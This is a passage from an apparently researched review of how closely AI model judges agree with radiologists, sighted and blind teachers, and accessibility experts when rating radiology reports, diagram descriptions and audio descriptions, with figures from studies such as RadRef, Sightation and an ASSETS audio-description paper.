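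One exception is *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026). Its grader uses MedGemma-27B, a medical VLM from Google, to estimate the probability that a chest X-ray shows each of 69 possible findings. It asks the model both whether the finding is present and whether the chest is free of it, then combines the answers to offset any tendency to answer yes. A second VLM describes the X-ray five times, and repeated mentions of a finding can raise its estimated probability. GPT-4o mini then classifies each finding as asserted, denied or not mentioned in the report being graded.

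In RadRef, asserting a finding scores its estimated probability minus 0.75, denying it scores 0.25 minus that probability, and leaving it out scores zero. In one case, the estimated probabilities were 0.80 for fluid around the lungs, 0.36 for a widened space between them and 0.02 for a collapsed lung. An AI-written report left out the fluid, which would have added 0.05 if asserted. It lost 0.39 for asserting the widening and gained 0.23 for correctly denying the collapsed lung. RadRef gives more weight to findings that matter for the patient's symptoms and to those with clear evidence in the image, then divides the total by the highest possible total for that X-ray.

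Two radiologists independently marked false findings and omissions in 100 AI-written and 100 radiologist-written reports on the same X-rays. RadRef's ranking of each X-ray's two reports by omissions correlated with the radiologists' ranking at 0.30 (Kendall's tau-b), compared with 0.39 between the two radiologists. The uncertainty intervals are wide (0.10 to 0.47 and 0.20 to 0.55), so RadRef may be nearly as good as a second radiologist at this, or much worse.

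RadRef did less well on false findings. Schwartz and colleagues paired AI-written reports of different patients and measured how often each grader ranked the two reports in the same order as a radiologist did. Guessing would give 50%. A version of RadRef designed for false findings agreed with one radiologist on 53% of pairs and with the other on 62%. CRIMSON, a grader that compares texts, reached 76% with both, so access to the image did not make RadRef the better grader. However, RadRef works before any radiologist has written a report, and it can detect findings that the draft and the reference both omit. Its performance depends on how well its VLM reads X-rays. When Schwartz and colleagues replaced MedGemma with another medical VLM, Lingshu-32B, agreement on an older set of reports fell from 73% to 69%.

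In *MedGEN-Bench*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025) used Lingshu-32B to score model outputs from 1 to 5 for X-rays, scans, pathology slides and clinical photographs. Three clinicians rated 1,000 of the same cases. The model's and clinicians' overall scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 and differed by an average of 0.95 points. Agreement was lower on the accuracy of clinical findings, with a correlation of 0.51 and an average gap of 1.19 points. These figures only partly concern written descriptions, because more than four-fifths of the benchmark consists of edited images or tasks that can combine images with text.

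The judge, Lingshu-32B, was also more lenient without a reference answer, scoring written answers to questions about images 0.33 points higher on average across the models tested. Yang and colleagues suggest that plausible answers that contradict the reference score higher when the judge cannot see it. In art, GPT-5 ranked descriptions almost as well from the image alone as with a reference, but a judge that understands the images less well may depend more on a reference.

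### Medical graders that compare texts

In *ClinFusion*, Yuan, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked six radiologists to look at the images for 300 cases and rank four AI-written reports on each for accuracy, completeness and clinical value. Of eleven automatic metrics, the team's own came closest to the radiologists' consensus. It uses a language model that doesn't see the images but compares each AI-written report with the original report and counts matched, missed and invented findings. The metric's Spearman correlation with the consensus was 0.57, and its top-ranked report matched the radiologists' in 55.5% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance.

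The radiologists' agreement with one another was 0.665 on Kendall's W, a scale from 0 to 1. If all six ranked every case, this corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of about 0.60 between two radiologists. The metric therefore agreed with the panel almost as well as one radiologist agreed with another. But a radiologist usually agrees more closely with a panel's consensus than with a single colleague, so the metric probably agreed with the panel less closely than a typical member did.

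Newer language models have brought little improvement on this task. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on 444 report passages that experts had scored from 0 to 5, covering nine types of imaging. With the team's best prompt, GPT-4.1 mini (2025) and the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol both had a Kendall correlation of 0.45 with the experts, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, at 0.46. More reasoning did not reliably help either. With an older prompt, Claude Opus's correlation fell from 0.45 at low reasoning effort to 0.20 at high effort.

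As with captions of everyday photographs, training on human ratings raised agreement, but the improvement transferred poorly to other collections. A small open model that Bologna and colleagues trained on expert scores reached a correlation of 0.58 on passages from the same collection, but only 0.19 on a different collection of chest X-ray reports.

*RadJEPA* (2026) reports much better results for small judges. Two clinical annotators and three language models of about 4 billion parameters graded 500 AI-written chest X-ray reports from 0 to 5. The annotators had a weighted kappa of 0.91 with each other, and each had at least "substantial" agreement with every model, which conventionally means a kappa above 0.6. One of the models was Qwen3-4B, the size of model that showed almost no correlation with experts in the tests by Bologna and colleagues. But Bologna and colleagues asked for a list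 of errors by type and computed a score from it, while the *RadJEPA* judges gave a single grade. Weighted kappa also gives partial credit for near misses, which can make agreement look closer than a rank correlation does.

Another weakness of comparing texts is that the score depends on how the radiologist wrote the reference. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) points out that a draft can score higher against one reference than another even when both references contain identical clinical findings. Radiologists differ, for instance, in how many normal findings they list. In many collections, the human raters also judged drafts by comparing them with a reference, so agreement with those raters shows that a grader can find differences between two texts, but not that it can tell whether either text is true of the image.

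### Errors that matter to clinicians

Clinicians care much more about some errors than others, while many graders count all differences equally. In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) took reports on 100 CT scans and had a language model write three altered versions of each, adding up to seven errors per version that were all meant to be clinically significant. For each version, two of four radiologists compared it with the original and recorded every error they found. They rated only 29% of the 1,582 recorded errors as significant, meaning that the error would change the patient's treatment or follow-up. Most of the recorded errors were invented findings or wrong degrees of certainty. A grader that counts all differences equally would therefore base most of its score on errors that radiologists consider minor.

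Confusing left with right or missing a collapsed lung can change a patient's treatment, but rewording a note about a harmless calcification does not. The importance of an error also depends on why the doctor ordered the scan. If the purpose was to rule out a blood clot in the lungs, leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical omission, but a grader that checks only abnormal findings would miss it because the statement describes a normal result. In another report, the same omission might not matter.

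Corbière and colleagues built a grader that matches the findings in two reports, sorts them into four levels of urgency and counts errors in the top three. With the open model Gemma 4 31B, the grader agreed with radiologists on significant errors as much as they agreed with one another. Radiologists who reviewed its decisions on 60 cases confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted. *CRIMSON* (2026) similarly reports that its error counts correlated more strongly with those of six radiologists when serious errors counted for more.

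Graders also agree with experts more on some kinds of error than on others. Bologna and colleagues found correlations of 0.52 to 0.59 between judges' and experts' error counts for false and missing findings. For wrong locations, wrong severity and errors about change since an earlier scan, the correlations were only 0.26 to 0.47, though these errors were rarer and the estimates are less certain. Most judges also counted too many errors in reports with few and too few in reports with many, even where they ranked the reports roughly correctly. RadRef has access to the image but still does not account for the side of the body, severity or change over time.

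### Small panels and expert disagreement

Expert ratings can reveal errors that lay raters miss and show which errors have serious consequences. But experts' time is expensive, so collections of these ratings are small and researchers reuse them. Researchers have tested many radiology graders on ReXVal, in which six radiologists counted errors in 200 candidate reports for 50 X-rays. The candidates were real reports on other patients, chosen for their similarity to the correct report, rather than reports generated by AI models. *ReEvalMed* (2025) argues that a high correlation with these ratings is not enough to show that a grader is clinically reliable.

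CRIMSON had the highest correlation with the ReXVal radiologists among the graders that Schwartz and colleagues compared. But on the two collections used by Bologna and colleagues, it did worse than GREEN, an older grader, when both ran on GPT-4.1 mini (0.26 against 0.33 on one and 0.22 against 0.42 on the other).

Some of the reported agreement also has little to do with detecting errors. Longer reports tend to contain more errors. When Schwartz and colleagues pooled reports on different patients in ReXVal, length alone had a correlation of 0.55 with the number of errors radiologists counted. In *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026), a text-only judge had correlations of 0.57 and 0.40 with expert error counts in two collections, but part of that agreement reflected the size of the reports and how each collection defined an error. *ReportQA* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 for a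 different grader on the first of these collections, which has only 100 pairs of reports and two radiologists. Comparing reports on the same image, as Schwartz and colleagues did in their main tests, avoids rewarding a grader just for recognising which patients have more complicated scans.

Small samples can make differences between a grader and experts look more meaningful than they are. In *MRI2Rep* (2026), two radiologists who saw only the liver scans accepted 75% and 70% of 40 AI-written reports. A grader using Claude 3.5 accepted 61.8%, which *MRI2Rep* presents as evidence that Claude is stricter. But 61.8% of 40 is not a whole number, so the grader must have judged a different set of reports. With only 40 reports, each radiologist's rate also has a margin of error of about 14 points. Even if the rates were identical, the grader and the radiologists might have accepted different reports.

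Experts often disagree with each other, and how much they disagree depends on the question. The liver radiologists agreed almost perfectly on which reports were acceptable (kappa 0.97). Among the experts in DOCENT, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.41 for omissions and 0.51 for mistakes, about the level found among lay raters of captions. The choice of expert can therefore change how good a grader looks. On omissions in AI-written reports from different patients, RadRef agreed with one radiologist on 64% of pairs but with the other on only 53%, close to chance.

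All of DOCENT's raters were sighted, although experts had written the references for accessibility. Accessibility experts, teachers of blind students and blind readers would need to judge how useful the descriptions would be to a blind person.

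## The same diagram descriptions rated by a model, sighted people and blind teachers

Sightation, a collection of descriptions of school science diagrams, adds blind readers to the comparison. Kang and colleagues presented it at the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It includes ratings from a vision-language model, sighted lay raters, and both sighted and blind or low-vision teachers at schools for the blind. The groups did not all rate the same diagrams or qualities, but they rated descriptions that the same models had written in the same ways.

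### Descriptions with and without a guide

The diagrams come from AI2D, a collection of about 5,000 illustrations from grade-school science material. People without special training can check descriptions of them. Two 2024 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-72B, each described every diagram twice. For the unguided description, the model received the diagram and a request for an explanatory paragraph of under 200 words. For the guided one, a VLM first wrote six questions and answers about the diagram, after being told that blind and low-vision users would rely on the resulting text instead of the image. The describing model then received the questions and answers along with the diagram.

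Kang and colleagues expected the questions to show the model which parts of a diagram matter most. In their example of a diagram showing the Earth's tilt and orbit, the unguided description has 180 words and the guided one has 113.

Two smaller versions of Qwen2-VL, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, also wrote descriptions with and without the guide, both before and after tuning (further training on Sightation, including the lay raters' preferences). Kang and colleagues could therefore check whether each group of raters thought the guide improved the descriptions from several models.

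### Who rated which qualities

The judge was QVQ-72B-Preview, an experimental reasoning model that Alibaba built on Qwen2-VL-72B and released in December 2024. It received a diagram with both descriptions and scored each description from 1 to 5 on factuality, informativeness, succinctness and diversity. Diversity here means conveying the diagram from several perspectives and in several effective ways.

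Thirty lay raters, recruited through an online forum, scored the same four qualities for 998 diagrams. Nearly every diagram had three raters. The sighted teachers also scored these qualities and estimated how useful each description would be to BLV people. The paper reports nine sighted teachers, but its list of participants has ten. Each teacher received 40 diagrams, each with two descriptions.

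The eight BLV teachers all had the most severe grade of blindness and had taught for between 1 and 28 years. They rated succinctness and diversity from the text alone, as well as how useful the text was as a summary, for answering multiple-choice questions about the diagram, and for answering open-ended ones. They also scored how interpretive the text was, from plain facts (1) to reasoned explanation (5).

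Kang and colleagues did not ask the BLV teachers about factuality or informativeness because both require checking the text against the diagram. That is a sound reason, but the model judge, QVQ, never rated usefulness, the quality on which BLV teachers have the most authority. As a result, only succinctness and diversity have scores from all four groups.

### Ratings of GPT-4o mini's unguided descriptions

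The following averages are for the descriptions that GPT-4o mini wrote without the guide.

| Quality | QVQ | Lay raters | Sighted teachers | BLV teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.43 | 4.13 | 3.35 | – |
| Informativeness | 4.20 | 4.37 | 3.43 | – |
| Succinctness | 4.11 | 3.56 | 2.78 | 2.43 |
| Diversity | 3.58 | 3.88 | 3.18 | 3.23 |
| Usefulness to BLV people | – | – | 3.35 | – |
| Usefulness as a summary | – | – | – | 2.95 |
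| Usefulness for multiple-choice questions | – | – | – | 3.20 |
| Usefulness for open-ended questions | – | – | – | 2.88 |

The judge's scores are fairly close to the lay raters', who were stricter on factuality and succinctness but more generous on the other two qualities. The sighted teachers gave lower scores than the judge on all four qualities, by about 1.1 points on factuality. The widest gap is on succinctness, where the judge's average is 1.7 points above the BLV teachers'. All three human groups gave succinctness their lowest average, while the judge gave its lowest to diversity. Generous scoring alone would not explain that difference, because it would raise every score without changing which quality came last.

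Some of the marks lost in the factuality score of 3.35 may be for correct background knowledge rather than false statements. The teachers' guidelines allowed a low score for a true statement that nobody could infer from the diagram, while GPT-4o mini's instructions encouraged it to explain points that a reader might wonder about and to avoid merely repeating what the diagram contained. The prompt for QVQ, the judge, also required descriptions to reflect only the diagram, but QVQ's high average suggests that it applied this rule less strictly than the teachers did.

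These gaps are weak evidence about calibration, however, because the teachers' averages vary widely between comparisons. Sighted teachers gave the unguided descriptions by Qwen2-VL-72B an average of 4.01 in one comparison and 3.21 in another, while the judge's averages for the same two comparisons were almost identical, at about 4.1. BLV teachers gave the guided descriptions by the tuned 2-billion-parameter model an average of 3.20 in one comparison and 4.27 in another, excluding the interpretiveness score. In most comparisons, the teachers' averages are consistent with about 40 ratings, so each probably comes from a single teacher.

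A strict teacher could therefore explain much of the gap between the judge and the sighted teachers on GPT-4o mini's descriptions. The gap was reversed with another teacher and another describing model. For unguided descriptions by the untuned 7-billion-parameter model, the sighted teachers' average factuality score was 4.82 and the judge's was 4.27. Kang and colleagues warn that scores are comparable only within a pair of guided and unguided descriptions.

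### Did the guide help?

The same teacher rated both descriptions in a pair, so comparing them removes most of the effect of some teachers being stricter than others. The table shows each group's average score without and then with the guide.

| Describing model | QVQ | Lay raters | Sighted teachers | BLV teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.08 → 4.03 | 3.98 → 3.96 | 3.22 → 3.35 | 2.94 → 3.09 |
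| Qwen2-VL-72B | 4.09 → 3.92 | 4.00 → 3.85 | 4.01 → 4.13 | – |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, untuned | 3.31 → 3.51 | – | 3.91 → 3.95 | 3.29 → 3.23 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, tuned | 3.33 → 3.52 | – | 4.34 → 4.49 | 2.64 → 3.20 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, untuned | 3.95 → 3.65 | – | 4.37 → 3.97 | 4.17 → 4.26 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, tuned | 3.95 → 3.64 | – | 3.97 → 3.95 | 4.14 → 4.09 |

Kang and colleagues do not report how often the groups' averages moved in the same direction, but this can be counted from their figures. The judge's average moved in the same direction as the lay raters' in both comparisons they share, as the sighted teachers' in four of six, and as the BLV teachers' in two of five. By this count, the judge seems to agree less with groups that are closer to the intended reader.

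The number of times the judge matches the BLV teachers depends on whether the teachers' average includes interpretiveness. The table uses the mean of succinctness, diversity and the three kinds of usefulness. Kang and colleagues also include interpretiveness in their printed averages, although they say that a low score for it does not imply lower quality. Including it raises the judge's matches to three of five, because the untuned 7-billion-parameter model's descriptions became much less interpretive with the guide (2.35 to 1.60). With interpretiveness included, that model's average falls from 3.87 to 3.82; without it, the average rises from 4.17 to 4.26.

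The judge and the lay raters can also disagree widely on individual qualities even when their averages move in the same direction. For GPT-4o mini's descriptions, both averages fell slightly with the guide. But the lay raters found the guided descriptions much more succinct (from 3.56 to 4.04) and much less informative (from 4.37 to 4.03), and these changes nearly cancelled out in their average. The judge's scores for both qualities moved by less than 0.04. The judge came closer to the lay raters on Qwen2-VL-72B's descriptions, which both scored clearly lower for informativeness and diversity with the guide.

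Each group's average covers different qualities, so comparing their scores for succinctness alone is fairer. The sighted teachers' succinctness scores moved in the same direction as the BLV teachers' in all five comparisons, but the judge's did so in only two. On diversity, the judge and the sighted teachers each matched the BLV teachers in three comparisons, and in one of the five the BLV teachers' average did not change. People who teach blind students may have a better sense than the judge of when a text wastes a listener's time. But this interpretation is based on one quality picked out after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

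### Larger models against smaller tuned ones

Two more comparisons were between a larger, untuned model without the guide and a smaller, tuned model with it. In both, the judge and the sighted teachers preferred the larger model's descriptions, while the BLV teachers preferred the smaller model's.

| Comparison | QVQ | Sighted teachers | BLV teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned 72B → tuned 7B | 4.10 → 3.65 | 3.21 → 3.01 | 3.71 → 4.35 |
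| Untuned 7B → tuned 2B | 3.92 → 3.55 | 4.75 → 4.44 | 4.15 → 4.27 |

The comparison between the 72-billion and 7-billion-parameter models produced the sharpest disagreement in the study. Blind and low-vision (BLV) teachers' score for usefulness with multiple-choice questions rose from 3.70 to 4.55, while sighted teachers' estimate of usefulness to BLV people fell from 3.35 to 2.98.

It isn't clear that the BLV teachers were right and the others wrong. The smaller model's descriptions covered less of the diagram according to both the judge, whose informativeness scores fell from 4.26 to 3.59, and the sighted teachers, whose scores fell from 3.33 to 2.95. The BLV teachers could not notice these omissions. They also had to imagine the exam questions, so their ratings show how useful the text seemed to them, and it might still lack the answer to a real question. Giving blind students actual questions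 and counting correct answers would test the descriptions' usefulness directly.

In the seven comparisons with BLV ratings, the judge's average moved in the same direction as the BLV teachers' average twice, and the sighted teachers' average did so three times. The sighted teachers, who teach blind students for a living, were therefore hardly better than the judge at predicting what their BLV colleagues would prefer overall.

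### Does the judge miss BLV perspectives?

Kang and colleagues conclude that the judge's ratings did not reflect how blind and low-vision readers assess a text, even though it was an advanced model for its time. Their figures are consistent with this but too limited to establish it.

Most of the differences are small. If individual scores typically vary by about one point, an average of 40 scores has a margin of error of about 0.3 either way. In four of the five comparisons of guided and unguided text, the BLV teachers' average changed by 0.15 or less. In the fifth, for the tuned 2-billion-parameter model, it rose from 2.64 to 3.20, and the judge's average also rose. The lay raters' average for GPT-4o mini's descriptions fell by 0.02, which could easily be chance even with nearly 3,000 ratings of each version.

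Counts of matches are just as unreliable. A judge that guessed the direction at random would match the BLV teachers in two or fewer of five comparisons half the time. CLIPScore, an older metric that does badly on detailed captions, rose with the guide in every comparison, which gives it three matches out of five, one more than QVQ. That extra match doesn't show that CLIPScore is better at judging what blind readers need.

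The study also gives no correlation between the judge's and the teachers' scores for individual descriptions. It compares only averages, and two groups can have identical averages while disagreeing about every description. It also lacks a human ceiling, since it doesn't report how closely two BLV teachers would agree about the same description. Kang and colleagues do report Cronbach's alpha, but this measures whether scores for different qualities tend to rise and fall together. It was 0.70 for the lay raters, 0.94 for the sighted teachers and 0.80 for the BLV teachers.

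A more basic problem is that Kang and colleagues never asked the judge, QVQ, for a BLV perspective. They prompted it to act as an expert and experienced educator, but did not mention blind readers or ask about usefulness. They did ask the sighted teachers to estimate how helpful each text would be to people with visual impairments. QVQ's scores therefore show that general quality ratings are a doubtful substitute for BLV ratings, but not whether a judge with a suitable prompt could predict them.

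QVQ was also an early reasoning model, and a current judge might do better. It is closely related to the Qwen models that wrote descriptions, and judges can give higher ratings to text from their own model family. This probably had little effect on the comparisons of guided and unguided text, because the same model wrote both descriptions. QVQ also didn't clearly rate Qwen2-VL-72B above GPT-4o mini. Their unguided descriptions averaged 4.09 and 4.08 from QVQ, and 4.00 and 3.98 from the lay raters. The relationship could matter more when QVQ compares Qwen2-VL-72B, the model it was built on, with a smaller model whose style has changed through tuning.

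### What sighted and BLV readers value

Other studies give better evidence that sighted and BLV readers want different things. Kang and colleagues built on research by Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2022), who asked 30 blind and 90 sighted readers to rank four kinds of chart description by usefulness. The descriptions gave the chart's type, title and axes; statistics such as the highest and lowest values; overall trends; or background explanation, such as the financial crisis behind a fall in share prices. Sighted readers ranked trends and explanation highest, while blind readers ranked statistics and trends highest and put explanation near the bottom, along with titles and axes.

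In their comments, 63% of the blind readers said that descriptions should leave out the author's interpretation and background, compared with 4% of the sighted readers. Some blind readers wanted to interpret the numbers themselves before reading anyone else's analysis. A judge that has learned sighted preferences could therefore reward commentary that many blind readers object to. There is also good reason to keep interpretiveness out of the BLV teachers' average in Sightation, because a higher score for commentary would otherwise count as an improvement.

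The two groups also differ over length. Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, placed images in Wikipedia articles and had crowd workers describe them for people who could not see them. Sixteen BLV participants and 59 sighted ones then rated 68 of the descriptions. BLV participants tended to give longer descriptions higher overall ratings, but sighted participants did not. Many guidelines for writing image descriptions recommend brevity, and Kreiss and colleagues suggest that sighted people may have absorbed this advice.

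This seems to conflict with the BLV teachers' low scores for succinctness in Sightation, but the crowd workers' descriptions averaged about 25 words, while those in Sightation averaged 188. A blind reader may well want more than a sentence or two and still object to a long paragraph that repeats itself. Three of the BLV teachers independently asked for text that was accurate, included the key elements and was not too long. A judge that always favored longer text, or always favored shorter text, would be wrong in one of these settings.

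Sighted and BLV readers partly agree. Kreiss and colleagues correlated the two groups' average ratings for each description and found coefficients of about 0.5 for overall quality and above 0.6 for how well the description captured relevant information. A judge that reproduced the sighted averages perfectly would therefore correlate with the BLV averages at only about 0.5 on overall quality. The true agreement between the groups is probably somewhat higher, because only four BLV participants rated each description, which makes their averages quite noisy.

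Hiding the image from sighted raters generally does not make them a better substitute for BLV readers. In the same study, sighted participants rated each description before and after seeing the image. Their ratings of overall quality and relevance correlated with those of BLV participants almost equally well both times, but the correlation for how well the image suited the article fell from 0.82 to 0.67 after they saw the image. The remaining differences must come largely from what the two groups want from a description, along with chance variation between raters.

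Both groups also cared about context, which most judges never receive. Kreiss and colleagues give the example of a park photograph with a gazebo in the centre and a sculpture in the foreground. A description of the gazebo's shape and roof is useful in an article about gazebos but not in one about sculpture. For BLV participants, a description's relevance to the article and how well it helped them imagine the picture predicted the overall rating about equally strongly. A judge that receives only the image and the description has to score the gazebo text the same in both articles. Adding the article to a VLM judge's prompt would be easy, but Sightation's judge and human raters all assessed diagrams without a surrounding lesson.

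Training models on sighted people's ratings is another way to test whether those ratings can serve BLV readers. Kang and colleagues tuned the smaller models that wrote the descriptions partly on lay raters' preferences, then asked BLV teachers to rate the results. Averaged over the five qualities, the teachers' ratings of the 2-billion-parameter model improved by about half a standard deviation, with or without the guide. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the change was slightly negative without the guide (−0.17) and almost zero with it (0.01). Sighted preferences may help a weak model avoid faults that everyone dislikes, but help less when a model already avoids most of them.

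In the chart study, blind readers agreed with each other less than sighted readers did. Most ranked the chart's type and axes as least useful, but in 101 of 450 rankings a blind reader put this information first. Four in ten said the best descriptions would combine several kinds of content. The eight teachers in Sightation have severe blindness, so their preferences may not match those of the children they teach or of people with low vision.

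Kapur and Kreiss found that reference-based metrics follow sighted ratings more closely than those of blind and low-vision (BLV) people, and they recommend building evaluation methods around specific groups of users. Finding enough BLV raters is difficult. Kreiss and colleagues recruited BLV participants through email lists because the crowdsourcing platforms that supply large sighted samples are inaccessible to blind workers. Kim and colleagues used sighted annotators because they considered it impractical to recruit enough BLV people for large-scale ratings.

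## Model ratings of audio description and visual assistance for blind people

Tests of model judges on accessibility text therefore usually use a substitute for ratings from blind and low-vision (BLV) people. Three recent studies used sighted accessibility experts, errors that another AI model had inserted, and sighted people who tried to rate on behalf of BLV users.

### Thirty audio descriptions and six qualities

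The expert standard comes from *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control*, a paper from the October 2026 ASSETS accessibility conference. The team chose ten YouTube videos of 1.5 to 5 minutes, including film trailers, a make-up tutorial and a children's programme about bald eagles. Each video had three audio descriptions, one by a volunteer, one by GPT-4o and one by Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The same synthetic voice read all 30, so raters could not identify the author from the delivery.

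Raters scored each description from 1 ("critical issue") to 5 ("just right") on six qualities. Four concern content: whether the description is accurate, puts important information first, keeps names and tone consistent, and stays objective. The other two concern delivery. One is the choice between inline narration, which fits into a pause in the dialogue, and extended narration, which stops the video. The other is timing, meaning whether the narration comes close to the action without covering dialogue or important sounds. Earlier research had mostly ignored delivery, but a blind quality-control specialist who advised the team often found accurate descriptions that were unusable because they covered essential dialogue or the music drowned them out.

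Each reference score is the median of ratings by three sighted accessibility experts. Two blind professionals helped design the six qualities, and the wording of the five levels drew on the quality-control specialist's criteria, but no blind person gave any of the reference ratings. The scores therefore reflect what sighted experts think blind audiences need. The team doesn't report how often the three experts agreed, so the models' agreement with the experts can't be compared with the experts' agreement with each other.

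Another 25 people then rated the same descriptions. Four had worked in accessibility, and 21 were graduate students who first attended a training session. Nineteen VLMs, from 2024 models such as GPT-4o mini to Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), did the same task.

People and models rated the narration under slightly different conditions. People watched the video and heard the narration. The models received the video and a text file with the dialogue, the narration and its start and end times, so they had to infer from the times what people could hear. The written scales also differed. The experts' instructions set a timing score of 2 for narration that occasionally overlapped important dialogue, while the models' prompt allowed a 4 for narration that slightly overlapped important audio. A model that followed its prompt could therefore differ from the experts' score by two points.

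### Item response theory and the partial credit model

The team gave each rating a credit of 2 if it matched the experts' score exactly, 1 if it was one point away, and 0 if it was further away. They analysed the credits with item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that relate a pupil's chance of answering correctly to the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the raters are the pupils, the descriptions are the questions, and the experts' scores are the correct answers. A description is difficult if few raters match the experts on it.

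For answers that can earn part marks, researchers often use the partial credit model, which Geoff Masters published in 1982. Rater n has an ability θ_n. Description i has two difficulties: δ_i1 for the step from 0 credit to 1, and δ_i2 for the step from 1 to 2. The probability that the rater earns credit x is

P(X_ni = x) = exp[Σ_{k=1..x} (θ_n − δ_ik)] / Σ_{h=0..2} exp[Σ_{k=1..h} (θ_n − δ_ik)],

where a sum with no terms equals zero. The probabilities of earning 0, 1 and 2 are thus in the proportions 1, e^(θ − δ1) and e^(2θ − δ1 − δ2).

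Suppose a description has step difficulties of −0.5 and 0.5. A rater with an ability of 0.5 has a 42% chance of matching the experts exactly, a 42% chance of being one point away and a 16% chance of getting no credit. For a rater with an ability of −1, the chances are 8%, 35% and 57%.

The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so both are on the same scale. Its unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds. When a rater's ability equals the second step difficulty, an exact match and a one-point miss are equally likely. Each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of the exact match by about 2.7.

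The team presents this method as an improvement on plain averages, but it does not change who comes first when raters have all rated the same descriptions, because the rater with more total credit always gets the higher ability score. Unlike plain averages, the method can compare raters who have rated different descriptions, so developers could test a new judge on a small set of especially informative ones. It also provides a fit statistic that flags erratic raters, such as one who matches the experts on difficult descriptions but not on easy ones. A value near 1 is normal, and the team treats values above 1.33 as a warning.

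### How the models compared with people

Each rater received a separate ability estimate for each quality. Averaging the published estimates gives the following figures, in logits.

| Quality | 25 people | 19 models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | −0.35 | 0.62 |
| Important information first | 0.21 | −0.25 | 0.46 |
| Consistency | 0.24 | −0.31 | 0.56 |
| Objectivity | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.07 |
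| Description method | 0.31 | −0.42 | 0.74 |
| Timing | 0.37 | −0.53 | 0.90 |

The team describes people as slightly ahead of the models on most qualities, with heavy overlap between the two groups. On accuracy, people's estimates range from −1.36 to 1.36 and the models' from −1.16 to 0.66. The average gap of 0.6 logits is still noticeable, since it raises the odds of an exact match over a one-point miss by about 80%. The groups barely differ on objectivity, but ratings varied widely within both, and the team suspects that this quality is more open to interpretation.

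According to the team, the models did worst relative to people on the choice of description method. The average gap is wider for timing, but only because of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Without those three models, the two gaps are about equal. To rate the method, a rater must judge whether the dialogue leaves enough room for the narration and whether the information is worth stopping the video for.

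On the hardest descriptions, almost no person or model was likely to give the experts' score. For accuracy and consistency, a rater needed an ability of about 0 to more than 1.5 logits, depending on the description, to have an even chance of matching that score exactly. Most people and models were between −1 and 1.

The models also differed greatly in how consistently they rated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded the warning level on all six qualities, with a fit value of 4.89 for putting important information first. Only one person exceeded it on as many as three qualities. The study doesn't separate the four people with accessibility experience from the students, so it can't show whether that experience brought ratings closer to the experts'.

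GPT-4o mini, one of the oldest and smallest commercial models tested, had the highest average rating ability of any model, ahead of the newer GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Only four of the 25 people had a higher average. Models that were better at answering questions about videos tended to be worse at rating descriptions of them. Across the seven models with published scores on Video-MME, a benchmark of questions about videos, the Spearman correlation between those scores and rating ability was −0.75.

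That result is fragile. The scores of the two Gemini 2.5 models came from their developer instead of the public leaderboard, and without these models the correlation shrinks to −0.40. A random ordering of the remaining five models would produce a correlation at least that negative about a quarter of the time. The figures do not establish that stronger models make worse judges, but they do give developers a reason to test a judge on the rating task itself before relying on its benchmark scores.

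### What a rater earns by always answering 4

The credit scheme favors cautious ratings. Suppose experts give ten descriptions two 5s, four 4s, three 3s and one 2. The table compares a rater who always answers 4 with one who always scores one point below the experts and so ranks the descriptions in the same order.

| Experts' score | Number of descriptions | Credit for always answering 4 | Credit for being one point stricter |
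|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Like mean error, a measure of closeness can give a higher score to a rater who makes no distinctions between descriptions. The first rater could get 65% of the credit without watching any videos, while the second gets only half despite possibly sorting good descriptions from bad ones perfectly.

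The fit statistic would probably not identify the first rater. If most raters tend to give high scores, a description that the experts scored 2 will appear difficult to score, and failing to match their score will appear normal. Fit values well below 1 are more suggestive of a rater who stays near the middle of the scale, because such a rater is often one point from the experts' score and seldom earns no credit. GPT-4o mini's values were below 0.75 on four of the six qualities. This is consistent with cautious scoring, though several people had equally low values and may have been steady raters.

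The team acknowledges that their analysis can't always distinguish expertise from scores that stay near the middle of the scale. They don't report how well a constant score would have done on the 30 descriptions, which would be easy to calculate, or how widely each model spread its scores. If the newer models used more of the scale and found more faults, that could explain part of their poor results.

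### Written reasons

Each model also had to justify its scores in writing, and the reasons were often weak even when the score was right. GPT-4o mini gave one description a 4 for timing, the same as the experts, and explained that the narration was occasionally mistimed, without saying where. One of the human raters also gave it a 4, but noted that the narration described a character's stance slightly before a spacecraft approached. A volunteer or developer could correct the timing only from the human rater's comment.

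Other reasons the models gave were false. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that some extended narration could have been inline because the dialogue had pauses, but those clips had no pauses. GPT-4o suggested shortening a description to fit a gap that didn't exist.

In two of the published examples, a model's score matched the experts' and earned full credit, but its reason fit a different score. Phi-4 gave a description a 4 for accuracy but wrote that it had "noticeable errors", the prompt's wording for a 3. NVILA-15B gave a 3 for objectivity, but its reason repeated the prompt's wording for a 4.

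People's reasons could be useful even when their scores earned no credit. For an origami video, one person gave consistency a 1 where the experts gave a 3, but pointed out that the narration used "slight curve" for an angled fold after using precise geometric terms elsewhere. Gemini 3.0 Flash gave a 4, which earned partial credit, but mentioned only an unspecified minor inconsistency in terminology.

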